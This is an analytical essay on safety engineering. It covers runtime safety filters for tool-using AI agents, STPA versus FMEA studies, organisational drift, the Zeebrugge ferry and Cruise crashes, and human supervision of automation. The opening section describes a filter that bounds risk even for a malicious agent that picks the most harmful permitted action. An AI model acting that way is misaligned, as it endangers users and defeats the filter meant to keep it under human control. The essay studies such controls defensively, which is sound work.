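*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes closer to a real guarantee by describing much less of the world. It presents a filter for AI agents that act through software tools, for example by deleting files or making payments. Engineers reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files or is inside a protected directory. For each combination of facts, the filter lists the permitted types of action. One of them, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

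The engineers then estimate from logs how often each action leads to each result. Because the logs are limited, the engineers use the worst probabilities they can't rule out. They also assume that the agent always chooses the permitted action most likely to end in harm. This gives an upper limit on the risk for any agent that obeys the filter, including a malicious one.

This caution requires a lot of data. Suppose there are 50 combinations of situation and action, and the engineers want 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. If an action might cause harm but didn't in 1,000 logged uses, the formula allows for a 6% chance of harm at each use. With 100,000 uses, the figure falls to 0.6%. When there is too little data, the filter has to forbid the action. Forbidding everything except HALT always meets the safety target, but Baheri and Wei call that filter "safe and useless". Their algorithm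 tries to forbid the actions whose removal reduces risk most and hinders the agent least.

In tests, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. If the episodes were independent and equally risky, that would put the rate of unsafe outcomes below about one in 350 with 95% confidence. In a file-system test, the filter also protected against a hazard that had never appeared in the logs. A simpler method that relied on the logged frequencies classified the system as safe and then failed. But the guarantee holds only if engineers list every result an action might have.

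The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei calculate that getting this slightly wrong raises the upper limit on the risk by half the number of steps multiplied by the size of the error, so small errors are tolerable only in short tasks. For a task of 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the limit rises by ten percentage points.

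### What a guarantee assumes

All these proofs require a state that the system can measure. The Cruise taxi's collision system calculated that the woman was beside the car when she was in front of it. Given that position, even a perfect filter would have kept the car away from the wrong place.

Mathematical guarantees also need limits on disturbances. If a car's braking rate may be anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², its designers should assume 4. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is then 50 m, compared with 33.3 m at the higher rate. On ice, at 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop, and the guarantee no longer applies because the braking rate is below the assumed minimum. Even when disturbances have a known limit, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) establishes only that the system stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set.

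Sudden changes are harder still. When the Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise taxi's lane in San Francisco, the taxi lost almost all of its space at once, so there was no gradual approach to the boundary for a barrier condition to slow. To guarantee against such a collision, Cruise would have had to assume that anyone near another car might be thrown into the lane, and its taxis would have crawled past almost every crosswalk.

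Finally, someone has to write the hazard as a function of the state, which is easy for distance and much harder for offensive language. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove that under certain conditions their filter keeps a language model's output a set distance from toxic text, and they demonstrate it in simulation on a small model. But a classifier decides what counts as toxic, so the proof does not cover insults that the classifier misses. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) warns that engineers give up the formal guarantees of the classical method when they let a language model set a controller's parameters from written instructions.

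### How far up the mathematics reaches

Some limits in an organisation do fit this form. If a hospital can receive at most four emergency patients an hour and needs two hours to call in extra staff, it should always keep eight beds free. These beds correspond to the car's spare distance, and the delay again determines how many are needed. A bus crash would break the assumption about arrivals, much as ice breaks an assumption made for the car.

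A safe set is much harder to define for a regulator. The DMV could not measure how many dangerous behaviours remained in Cruise's software, and it had no equation for how the company would respond to an order. It could have assumed a limit on how badly a company might behave, but almost any permit would have counted as unsafe under a limit that allowed for concealment, and a limit that assumed complete reports would have failed in October 2023. At this level, the idea of a safe set can help people think about margins and delays, but it can't supply a proof.

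Control theorists can fairly reply that a partial guarantee is still worth having. If a filter prevents one kind of collision whatever the neural network does, the company's engineers no longer need to predict every command the network might give. They can concentrate on checking that the brakes, the sensors and the response time still match the assumptions behind the guarantee. Leveson also wants designers to pass these assumptions on to operators.

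But the guarantee covers only the listed hazards, and enforcing one constraint can make another hazard worse, as happened with the thrust reversers at Warsaw. Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can always stop safely, which is reasonable for many file operations but false for a car on a freeway.

The Cruise crash shows how the two approaches could work together. A filter designed only to avoid obstacles would have allowed the taxi to pull over, because the road ahead was clear. STPA yields the missing rule that the taxi must stay still if it may have hit a person. Engineers could store "someone may be trapped" as a yes-or-no value and have the filter block every command to move while it was true.

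## Does whole-system analysis find hazards that component analysis misses?

Someone who has read about the crash can easily write the rule that would have kept Cruise's taxi stationary. To learn whether STPA finds such hazards beforehand, researchers have to give the same system to people who use different methods and compare the hazards they find.

### Three methods in a classroom

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared STPA with either method. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock car brakes, and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different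 system, so a strong group could not raise the results of only one method.

For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated what share of all reported requirements came from each method. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing inputs or wrong outputs, and counted how many types each method covered. The table gives the averages over the three systems.

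| Method | Share of requirements | Share of types | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |

The STPA groups wrote the longest lists, but the first column doesn't show how much the other groups missed. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, and they would add up to more if a requirement found by two groups had been credited to both. Either no requirement appeared on two lists, which is hard to believe for a train door, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted repeated requirements separately.

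The STPA groups also worked for longer. On these averages, they produced 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% more time, so they produced only about 10% more per minute. They produced about 45% more per minute than the fault tree groups. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours, so they might have found more without the time limit.

The share of types is the better measure because repeats don't affect it. STPA was again well ahead of fault trees, but only slightly ahead of FMEA. Some of the types came from Leveson's classification of how control can fail. STPA is built around the same ideas, so the scoring may have favoured it a little.

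Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant. But the students worked in groups, so the comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and an engineer who has used FMEA for twenty years might get much better results with it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write more software requirements with STPA, but weak evidence that they find hazards nobody would find with FMEA.

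### One braking system, two analysts

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the hazards that the two methods found in the same system. The system detects obstacles in front of a car, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, a consultant with about 25 years of experience in software testing, then applied FMEA without reviewing Sulaman's results. Both worked from the same documents without a time limit, and they later estimated that they had taken about the same time.

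Sulaman listed 22 hazards using STPA, and Beer listed 21 using FMEA. The paper concludes that the two methods gave similar results and complemented each other. It reports that both methods found 13 of the hazards, only STPA found nine, and only FMEA found eight. The nine appears to be a mistake, because two of the STPA hazards are so broad that each matches two from FMEA. The 13 shared FMEA hazards therefore match only 11 from STPA, leaving 11 of the 22 STPA hazards unmatched. The percentages in the paper's breakdown by type also fit 11.

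| Found only with FMEA (8) | Found only with STPA (11) |
|---|---|
| Wrong signals from the vehicle's sensors | Wrong input from the object detector |
| Wrong readings from the radar or camera | Missing collision warning |
| Brake controller fails to operate the brakes | Missing, wrong or false collision assessment (3) |
| Failed switch from automatic to manual braking, or back (2) | Missing, wrong or false brake signal (3) |
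| Engine ignition not activated | Braking system brakes without need |
| Slow operating system | Missing signal to limit air or fuel |
| Attacker posing as a sensor | Missing signal to switch off the engine |

Several of these look like the same problem under two names. Wrong readings from the radar or camera are the same as wrong input from the object detector. Beer also listed a failure to display the warning, which sounds like Sulaman's missing collision warning, but the paper pairs it with a warning that stops too soon. With stricter matching, STPA's clearest addition is sudden braking caused by a false signal, and FMEA's are the slow operating system and the attacker.

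STPA's fixed questions about each command lead an analyst to the false signal, while an FMEA covers it only if the analyst thinks to list it as a failure. Multiplying FMEA's ratings can also rank a severe hazard low. Beer gave the attacker the highest severity but a very low probability, so its product was the lowest of all 21, below that of a failed warning display.

Most entries in the table are causes rather than hazards under the *STPA Handbook*'s definition, and many of them lead to the same hazard, a car too close to an obstacle to stop. An analyst who splits one hazard into ten causes will therefore appear to have found ten times as much as an analyst who lists it once. This problem affects almost every comparison that relies on counting.

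Sulaman and colleagues found that STPA gave a fuller account of causes, especially late or lost messages between components. They attribute this to its fixed questions about commands that come too late or not at all. Neither analyst listed a human error, although the driver might ignore the warning or press the wrong pedal. They suggest this is because the system involves little human input. Even so, the study did not show STPA's ability to identify human error, which Leveson's school presents as one of its strengths.

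### Comparisons by STPA's developers

As Sulaman and colleagues point out, earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had created STPA or helped develop it. The best known uses a worked example about an aircraft's wheel brakes from ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended practice for safety assessment. ARP 4761 combines fault trees, FMEA and a check for common causes. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) describes applying STPA to the same brakes. In a longer report on the example, Leveson's team concluded that STPA identified hazards that the standard process had missed, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations.

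The report prompted a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Matthew Squair noted that Leveson's team had only rerun the standard's own example. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied that this was a normal way to compare methods. He agreed that engineers needed something better than the traditional methods but was wary of generalising from the result. His caution is justified, because people write worked examples to teach a procedure and may leave out hazards they would include for a real aircraft.

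Two other comparisons avoid this problem because they used official analyses of real projects. Sulaman and colleagues summarise both. In one, Fleming, Leveson and others studied a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude where the usual separation rules would prevent it. They found 19 safety requirements missing from both official documents. In the other, Leveson and her co-authors studied a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. They reported that STPA found every cause in the fault trees used to certify the spacecraft, as well as further causes in its software and design.

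These results are harder to dismiss because professionals produced the official analyses for actual use. But the STPA teams worked second, so they could look for gaps in the published analyses, and they wanted their method to do well. A fair test would reverse the order at least once, giving engineers a finished STPA and asking what they could add with FMEA. Beer came fairly close to this when he analysed the braking system after Sulaman, though without the earlier results to build on. He also found hazards missing from the first list.

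### Digital controls in nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had a practical reason to compare methods of analysing failures. Its members were replacing old plant controls with digital ones and found that the usual methods did not work as well as they wanted. EPRI briefed a committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the problem in September 2013. In the transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), project manager Ray Torok explains that an analyst who starts from every small part spends much of the effort on failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that starting from the dangerous outcomes could shrink a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from 1,000 pages to 100.

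Torok also told the committee that faulty software can be safe if the plant's design contains the effects of the faults, and that fault-free software can still cause trouble if its requirements are wrong. The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, agreed, saying that he had never seen a program delivered without errors, however long it was tested, yet the systems had worked. Both points support Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

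EPRI compared six approaches and found that none was sufficient, so engineers had to combine several, according to an NRC meeting summary. The main ones were event trees (diagrams of what may follow from a first failure), two kinds of FMEA, and STPA. John Thomas, Leveson's co-author, was on EPRI's team at the 2013 briefing, so it is unlikely that EPRI reached this conclusion because it didn't know STPA well. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories later developed a procedure for digital hazards that draws on both STPA and fault trees.

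In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a Finnish review of methods for nuclear plants, Teikari (2014) described practical experience with STPA as very positive. Teikari reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed, but asked for more experience from independent users.

Combining the methods is sensible on the evidence so far. STPA can show that a false brake signal is dangerous, and a fault tree can then help estimate how often two sensors will produce that signal together. But a company that runs both has to pay for two analyses, and none of these comparisons shows how many extra accidents the second one prevents.

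### Aviation regulators try it on real aircraft

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the FAA, describes a test that checked STPA's findings against later events. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems whose makers had already completed the standard assessments. The organisers then revealed flaws and safety events that had emerged in service and that neither the STPA teams nor the original teams had known about.

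Testing teams on flaws that have caused trouble in service removes much of the problem with counting reported flaws. Those flaws are real, and a team cannot improve its score by splitting one into five entries. Thomas and Van Houdt report that participants using STPA found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked.

However, their key findings are the participants' judgements. On every survey question, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed, and all respondents thought that STPA gave them a better way to identify assumptions about automation and people. The key findings don't include how many of the known flaws each method caught, or how many false leads it produced. The organisers also weren't neutral, since Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors at the FAA.

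Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems more reliably than current practice did in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. They gave this opinion after discussing what had gone wrong, so it relies on hindsight, as does any analysis of the Cruise crash. Some had missed part of the discussion.

Thomas and Van Houdt advise every STPA team to include an expert facilitator, who will usually need years of experience leading large projects, and warn that success is limited without one. Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, call STPA a simple method that does not demand much experience. If Thomas and Van Houdt are right, the Stuttgart students probably saw only part of what STPA can do. But a company would then have to include the facilitator in the cost of STPA, and a poor result would be hard to count against the method because its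 supporters could always blame the facilitator.

### Would another team find the same hazards?

Sulaman and Beer used different methods, but they also had different careers and habits. If two engineers using FMEA would have produced lists that differed just as much, the choice of method explains none of the difference. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two analysts given the same information will very probably reach different results. The Stuttgart experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts either, because only one group applied each method to each system.

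Analysts using STPA should agree more on some steps than on others. Sulaman found 14 commands or signals in the braking system, and each can be unsafe in four ways, so any analyst would face the same 56 questions. Analysts are more likely to differ earlier, when they decide which controllers belong in the control structure, and later, when they imagine causes. In the Cruise case, for example, an analyst who left out the engineers responsible for the map might never have asked how a wrong lane label could set the car moving. Fault trees leave analysts similar freedom, as the seven explanations of the Cali crash showed.

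Disagreement can be useful if the teams pool their lists. Suppose two teams each find 20 hazards and 10 of them are the same. Team A has found half of Team B's hazards. If the teams searched independently, it has probably found about half of all the hazards there are:

- Estimated total: 20 × 20 / 10 = 40
- Found by at least one team: 20 + 20 − 10 = 30
- Still missing: 40 − 30 = 10

The true number of missed hazards is probably higher than this rough estimate, because both teams will find the obvious hazards and may overlook the obscure ones. A regulator who receives only one analysis, whatever the method, cannot make even this estimate, because it depends on the overlap between two analyses.

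### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing trial would use one system that has several years of service records and is unfamiliar to the teams analyzing it. Otherwise, an engineer who remembered a news report could identify a hazard from memory rather than through analysis. The researchers would give every team the design documents as they stood before the system entered service and withhold information about later incidents.

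Researchers would randomly assign teams of practising engineers to one of three conditions. Some teams would use STPA. Others would use FMEA and fault trees together, as engineers in the component tradition often do. The rest would discuss what could go wrong without a set method, to show whether either procedure improves on experienced engineers' own thinking. All teams would have the same amount of time, and each method would have an expert facilitator.

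Each team would rank its findings and submit only the top 50, so that a long list brought no advantage. An editor would rewrite all the findings in the same plain language, because a phrase such as "unsafe control action" would reveal which method a team had used. Judges would then decide whether each finding described a later incident closely enough that an engineer could have prevented it. A finding as vague as "The software may behave unexpectedly" should receive no credit.

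The number of teams depends on how much teams with the same method differ. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is:

teams per method = 16 × (spread between teams / difference to detect)²

Suppose component teams foresee 40% of the incidents and STPA teams 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points, and that scores within each method have a standard deviation of 15 points. The trial would then require 16 × (15 / 20)² = 9 teams for each method, or 36 to detect a difference of 10 points. If each team has five engineers working for two weeks, even the smaller trial would take 90 person-weeks for each method.

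Researchers could use a language model as an additional analyst. They could run it fifty times with each method at little cost and measure how much its results varied, which would be far too expensive with people. They would have to make sure that its training data did not include the incidents.

Later incidents are an imperfect standard because the worst hazards may be too rare to have caused any. Counting near misses would help, and engineers could test other serious findings in simulation. The trial would also measure only what teams find, not whether managers act on it, as Cruise's managers failed to do.

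The hardest part of a trial may be getting access to a suitable system. Participants in the FAA project observed that a company has little reason to tell regulators about weaknesses it has found with a new method, since this could delay approval. The FAA is better placed to run the trial because it has already compared findings with events that the teams did not know about. Its staff recommend choosing a real application next and having a core team analyse it with STPA. If a second team analysed the same application with only the standard methods, the FAA could begin to compare the methods properly.

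## Can a control model account for drift and adaptation?

Even a complete hazard analysis of a new design describes the system only as it was on the day the analysis was done. Afterwards, staff discover shortcuts, managers cut budgets, and equipment ends up in places its designers never considered. Safety researchers call one kind of change drift, when pressure from cost and workload gradually moves everyday practice toward the edge of what is safe. If safety is a control problem, a control model should explain why drift happens and give people a chance to notice it before an accident.

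### Rasmussen's migration model

Rasmussen described daily work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Work that crosses the first makes the company fail economically, work that crosses the second demands more effort than the staff will accept, and work that crosses the third is no longer safe. Within these boundaries, people can do the same job in many different ways.

Two steady pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act inside this space. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves the work away from an unacceptable workload. Both tend to move the work toward the unsafe edge.

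Practice also varies from day to day, for example when a colleague is ill or a delivery is late. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. On their own they would change practice in no particular direction, but people are more likely to repeat the ones that save time or money.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks every prescription twice. On a busy day she rechecks only the unfamiliar drugs, nothing goes wrong, and she finishes on time, so she does it again. When a colleague leaves, the manager sees that the pharmacy is coping and doesn't replace him. Nobody has decided to abolish the second check. Safety-II researchers study this kind of everyday adjustment, mostly for how it contributes to success.

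The three boundaries also differ in the feedback they give. The pharmacist knows when she is overworked and the manager knows when the pharmacy overspends, but neither can tell how close they are to poisoning a patient. A safety campaign can push practice away from the safety boundary, but Rasmussen warned that it works only while it lasts, because the other two pressures never stop.

### The ferry at Zeebrugge

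On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people (Marine Accident Investigation Branch, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 2015). The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, and the captain could not see them from the bridge.

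Rasmussen's diagram of the accident has two main branches. One shows why the ship was less stable than it should have been. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely sent overloaded vehicles, and the people who managed passenger numbers let too many on board. The other branch shows why the crew docked and departed as they did. The company had moved the ferry from the Calais route to Zeebrugge, and its operations managers were pressing for quick departures.

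The move mattered because the two ports had different berths. At Zeebrugge the ramp could not reach the ferry's upper vehicle deck at high tide, so the crew lowered the bow by pumping water into tanks there. The bow was still low when the ship sailed, which brought the open doors closer to the sea.

The company's standing orders required the captain to assume the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem. Silence could therefore mean the doors were closed or that nobody had looked. In control terms, the captain had no feedback about the doors, and he gave the command to sail based on a process model that nothing could correct.

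Moving a ship between routes helps a company use its fleet, and departing promptly keeps the ship on schedule, but each practice was safe only if the other departments did not reduce their own safety margins.

### Why layered defences hide their own decay

Engineers protect dangerous systems with several defences, so that one lapse does not cause an accident. Rasmussen pointed out that this has a drawback, because nothing visible happens when one defence lapses.

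Suppose, with invented figures, that a crewman forgets to close a ferry's doors once in 1,000 sailings, and that an officer who checks the doors catches 99 of every 100 lapses. The ferry then sails with open doors once in 100,000 departures. If the officer stops checking, the rate rises a hundredfold to once in 1,000, but there is still a 90% chance that the doors will be closed on all of the next 100 sailings. At five sailings a day, the first open-door departure would take 200 days on average, and by then skipping the check would be normal practice. The crewman may meanwhile have grown less careful because he believes the officer is still checking.

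Counting accidents is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of decay. Watching the defence itself is much quicker. If the officer now skips half the checks, an inspector who observes ten sailings chosen at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one skipped check, provided the officer doesn't behave differently under observation.

Rasmussen thought the older school's risk calculations could help here. A regulator who accepts a chemical plant based on a risk analysis also accepts the assumptions in that analysis, such as how often staff test a valve. The operators then have to keep those assumptions true. Rasmussen suggested feeding data on maintenance and human performance from the running plant into a "live" risk analysis. He thought this should be easier than the original analysis because nobody has to predict how the staff will behave.

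### People use up added margin

Rasmussen warned that if more margin is added to counter drift, people will very likely adapt and use it up. He cited the example of anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can usually still steer.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people aim for a level of risk they are willing to accept. On this theory, called risk homeostasis, drivers who feel safer will drive less cautiously until the risk is back where it was. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of the theory in ordinary German traffic. The researchers chose anti-lock brakes because the brakes had performed well in trials and few cars had them yet. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than drivers with conventional brakes who covered the same distance in similar conditions.

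Later American figures are less favourable to Wilde. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a report for NHTSA, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced nonfatal crashes by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, but had close to zero effect on fatal crashes. According to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009), earlier government studies found that deaths rose, but the new one used 11 years of data and much larger samples.

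The zero net effect on fatal crashes combines an increase in some types of crash with a decrease in others. Automotive Fleet (2009) quotes the report's finding that more cars ran off the road, while fewer hit pedestrians or, on wet roads, other vehicles. Cars may have run off the road more often because drivers went faster, or because frightened drivers swerved and their wheels now responded to the steering. Crash totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

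TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that accidents increased among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the brakes worked. It suggested that the design kept many drivers from benefiting, perhaps because they could not press the pedal as hard as younger men. On this explanation, the increase came from a poor match between the brakes and the driver, not from drivers taking more risks.

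Anti-lock brakes can also affect other road users. In crash data from five US states, they made a car about 32% less likely to hit the car in front on a wet road, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second figure is quite uncertain, but an increase is plausible because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

Drivers probably use up some of the margin, but the American figures don't support the claim that they always use up all of it. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) likewise describes earlier research as showing that adaptation may cancel a measure's benefit "partly or completely".

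Rasmussen did not fully accept Wilde's account. He thought people respond to how the car behaves near the point where they would lose control, rather than to an abstract quantity called risk. A tyre that grips better but lets go without warning may therefore be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because a driver who has used up the extra grip has less chance to recover. He recommended making the boundary easier to see and letting people practise near it. He argued that operating close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably.

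### When the correction comes too late

A company that detects drift still has to correct it in time. The following example is invented, and its numbers do not come from Rasmussen or Leveson. A company measures its safety margin in points, with a target of 100. Drift removes 2 points a month. Each month the managers read a report on the margin as it was T months ago and restore 20% of the gap they see:

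next month's gap = this month's gap + 2 − 0.2 × (gap T months ago)

The gap stops changing when the managers restore as much margin as drift removes. This happens when 0.2 × gap = 2, which gives a gap of 10 and a margin of 90. The margin cannot settle at 100, because managers who saw no gap would restore nothing.

Whether it settles at 90 depends on the delay. The table follows two companies that both start with a margin of 100:

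| Age of the report | First low | Next high | Next low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 82 (month 11) | 96 (month 25) | 85 (month 39) |
| 12 months | 70 (month 17) | 126 (month 40) | 24 (month 62) |

With a six-month delay, the swings shrink and the margin approaches 90. With a twelve-month delay, each swing is larger than the last. In month 17 the second company has a gap of 30 points, but its managers are reading about month 5, when the gap was only 10. In month 31 the margin is already above target, but the managers are reading about month 19 and add almost 6 more points. When the surplus appears in their reports, they see it as waste and start cutting, again a year late.

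If k is the share of the gap that managers restore each month, the swings die out only when:

k < 2 sin(π / (2(2T + 1)))

The angle is in radians. At the limit, the gap rises and falls in a regular wave that repeats every 2(2T + 1) months, and substituting this wave into the equation gives the formula. The limit is 0.24 for a six-month delay and 0.13 for a twelve-month delay, so a rate of 0.2 is stable in the first company and unstable in the second.

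If the second company corrected more gently, at a rate of 0.1, its swings would die out, but the margin would settle at only 80. Faster reports would be better because they would let the company correct firmly and keep the gap small. The managers could also estimate today's gap from the old report by adding the drift since then and subtracting the repairs they have already ordered. This is what Leveson means by a process model good enough to predict.

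The growing swings depend on the assumption that managers cut a surplus as readily as they fill a gap. If they never cut, the swings stop growing, but the margin still falls to 70 about every four and a half years. Real organisations have no single number for their margin, so the example can't forecast anything about them. It shows only that conscientious managers can make a system less safe by responding to old information.

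Long delays are common higher up the hierarchy. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. In the example, a six-year delay would limit the correction to about 2% of the gap each month and keep the margin from settling above 8. This supports his view that regulators should set goals and leave the detailed rules to people who see the results sooner.

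### Simulating an organisation

System dynamics is a method for simulating many such loops together. An analyst links quantities such as staffing, inspections and public concern with equations that include delays, and a computer calculates how they change over the years. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) combines the method with STPA to study the public water system of Ontario, Canada, where contaminated drinking water killed people in the town of Walkerton in 2000.

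One loop in her model concerns public awareness. An outbreak of disease makes people demand better oversight, which reduces the risk of another. If years then pass without an outbreak, concern is likely to fade, and support for inspections may fade with it.

Leveson argues that adaptation is not random, because people are searching for better ways to meet their goals, and that it "should be predictable and potentially controllable". The direction of drift may well be predictable, but its speed is much harder to predict because nobody has measured how quickly public concern turns into inspections. An analyst with a dozen uncertain numbers can usually adjust them until the simulation reproduces a past accident, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model.

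The leading indicators she developed in later work don't need such equations. Engineers write down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends, decide how to check each one, and plan what to do if it stops being true. The makers of the first programmable pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults. They could have checked the age on each implant record and repeated the hazard analysis when the first child received one.

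The indicators can also detect change that doesn't involve cost pressure. Leveson calls it asynchronous evolution when one part of a system changes and the others do not. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from the Ariane 4 but kept the Ariane 4's guidance software. In 1998, controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory partly because nobody had told them about a change to a gyroscope procedure.

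Leveson presents early warning as something these tools could make possible. She built the Ontario model after the Walkerton outbreak and does not claim that it predicted an accident. A successful warning would be hard to prove, since managers who acted on it might prevent the accident. But analysts could publish forecasts of more frequent events, such as missed inspections, and compare them with the results a year later. Without such a record, a simulation is more useful for exploring how an organisation might drift than for deciding whether it is about to have an accident.

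### Is drift visible only afterwards?

If a manager reduces inspections and a ship later sinks, an investigator will call her decision drift, although it would have counted as an efficiency gain had there been no accident. This is a serious objection to Rasmussen's model, because he drew his evidence from disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and did not compare them with companies that were under the same pressure but had no accident. Those companies may have drifted just as far and been lucky, or they may not have drifted at all.

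The model is also difficult to refute, because the two gradients can explain any movement toward the edge, and a safety campaign or some other opposing pressure can explain any movement away from it. To test the model, researchers would have to measure the pressures first and then predict which way practice will move. Without waiting for an accident, they could record how often officers check the doors on ferries with short and long stops in port, and see whether the checks decline faster on the ships with short stops.

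Some people had seen the danger before the Zeebrugge disaster. The formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen found that the company's ferries had previously sailed with open doors, and that captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Managers refused. This counts against the claim that nobody can see drift in advance, though hindsight affects this evidence too. Managers refuse many requests, and investigators look only at the ones that precede a disaster. A fair test would also count the warnings that were not followed by an accident.

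Before an accident, it is therefore easier to detect that a system is drifting toward the limit of safe operation than to tell how close it is. An inspector can find that officers check the doors less often than last year without knowing how many missed checks the ship can survive. Rasmussen believed that analysts could identify the limits for power and process plants, where the hazards are well understood and the design restricts how an accident can unfold. For less structured work, he called identifying them "still a research issue", and his advice to make the boundary visible is hard to follow when nobody knows where the boundary is.

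### Scenarios fixed at design time

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that STPA has a similar difficulty. Its users identify dangerous scenarios while designing a system, but the system and its surroundings keep changing. The number of situations also grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The comparison with FMEA involved 56 questions about the braking system. If the answers depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road was wet, there would be 57,344 questions.

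Harel's main example is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2001. A soldier had entered the position of a Taliban target into a GPS unit and then changed its battery. The unit restarted in navigation mode and replaced the target's coordinates with its own. Nothing had broken, but the soldier was still using the unit for targeting.

He proposes that engineers define a limited set of operating scenarios and have the running system check that every part is following the same one. If two parts are following different scenarios, normal operation stops until they match again. If the system cannot determine which scenario applies, it allows only cautious actions. At Kandahar, a check like this could have blocked the coordinates because the unit was no longer in targeting mode.

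This is a promising way to catch sudden mismatches, but it would not catch most drift. For example, if a ferry's officers gradually stop checking the doors, everyone still agrees that the ship is preparing to leave. Engineers also have to write Harel's scenarios at design time, so his method shifts part of the problem rather than solving it. Some systems, such as a car in fast traffic, have no cautious action to fall back on.

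The criticism applies more to engineers who file an STPA away once a product is on sale than to Leveson's theory. She wants hazard analysis to continue throughout a system's life, and her leading indicators are meant to show when the analysis is out of date. But STPA's four steps do not specify who will check an assumption five years later or who will pay for the check.

### Safety arguments that change in operation

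A safety case can go out of date in the same way. Some engineers therefore connect its claims to measurements from daily use, so that a bad result prompts a review of the argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Unlike ordinary performance figures, each indicator is tied to a particular claim that it could prove wrong.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how this might work. After its software update in December 2025, the company in effect claimed that its cars would now stop for a bus with flashing red lights. A suitable indicator would be the number of violations per 1,000 encounters with such buses. Before releasing the update, Waymo would have to set a limit and decide what to do if the cars exceeded it, such as keeping them off school routes at certain hours.

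For this indicator, Waymo could have compared the Austin school district's record of violations with the cars' data within days of the update. A car that fails to recognise a stopped school bus may also fail to record the violation, so a count based on the car's perception could miss the most important errors.

A limit set in advance also makes a bad result harder to explain away. If Cruise had adopted a written rule to ground the fleet whenever a car moved with a person underneath, its managers might still have kept the cars on the road after the San Francisco crash, but they would have had to break the rule openly.

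## Can people supervise autonomous components?

Many companies rely on a person to step in when an autonomous component goes wrong, even though that person may have little time to act. Someone supervising a test car may have two seconds to decide whether to brake, whereas Cruise's managers had hours to decide whether to ground the fleet after the San Francisco crash.

In Leveson's terms, a person supervising an automated car is another controller. A steering wheel and a brake pedal let the supervisor act, but the supervisor also needs timely feedback and an accurate process model. The model is the harder part, because the supervisor has to keep track of both the road and the software driving the car.

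### Mode confusion

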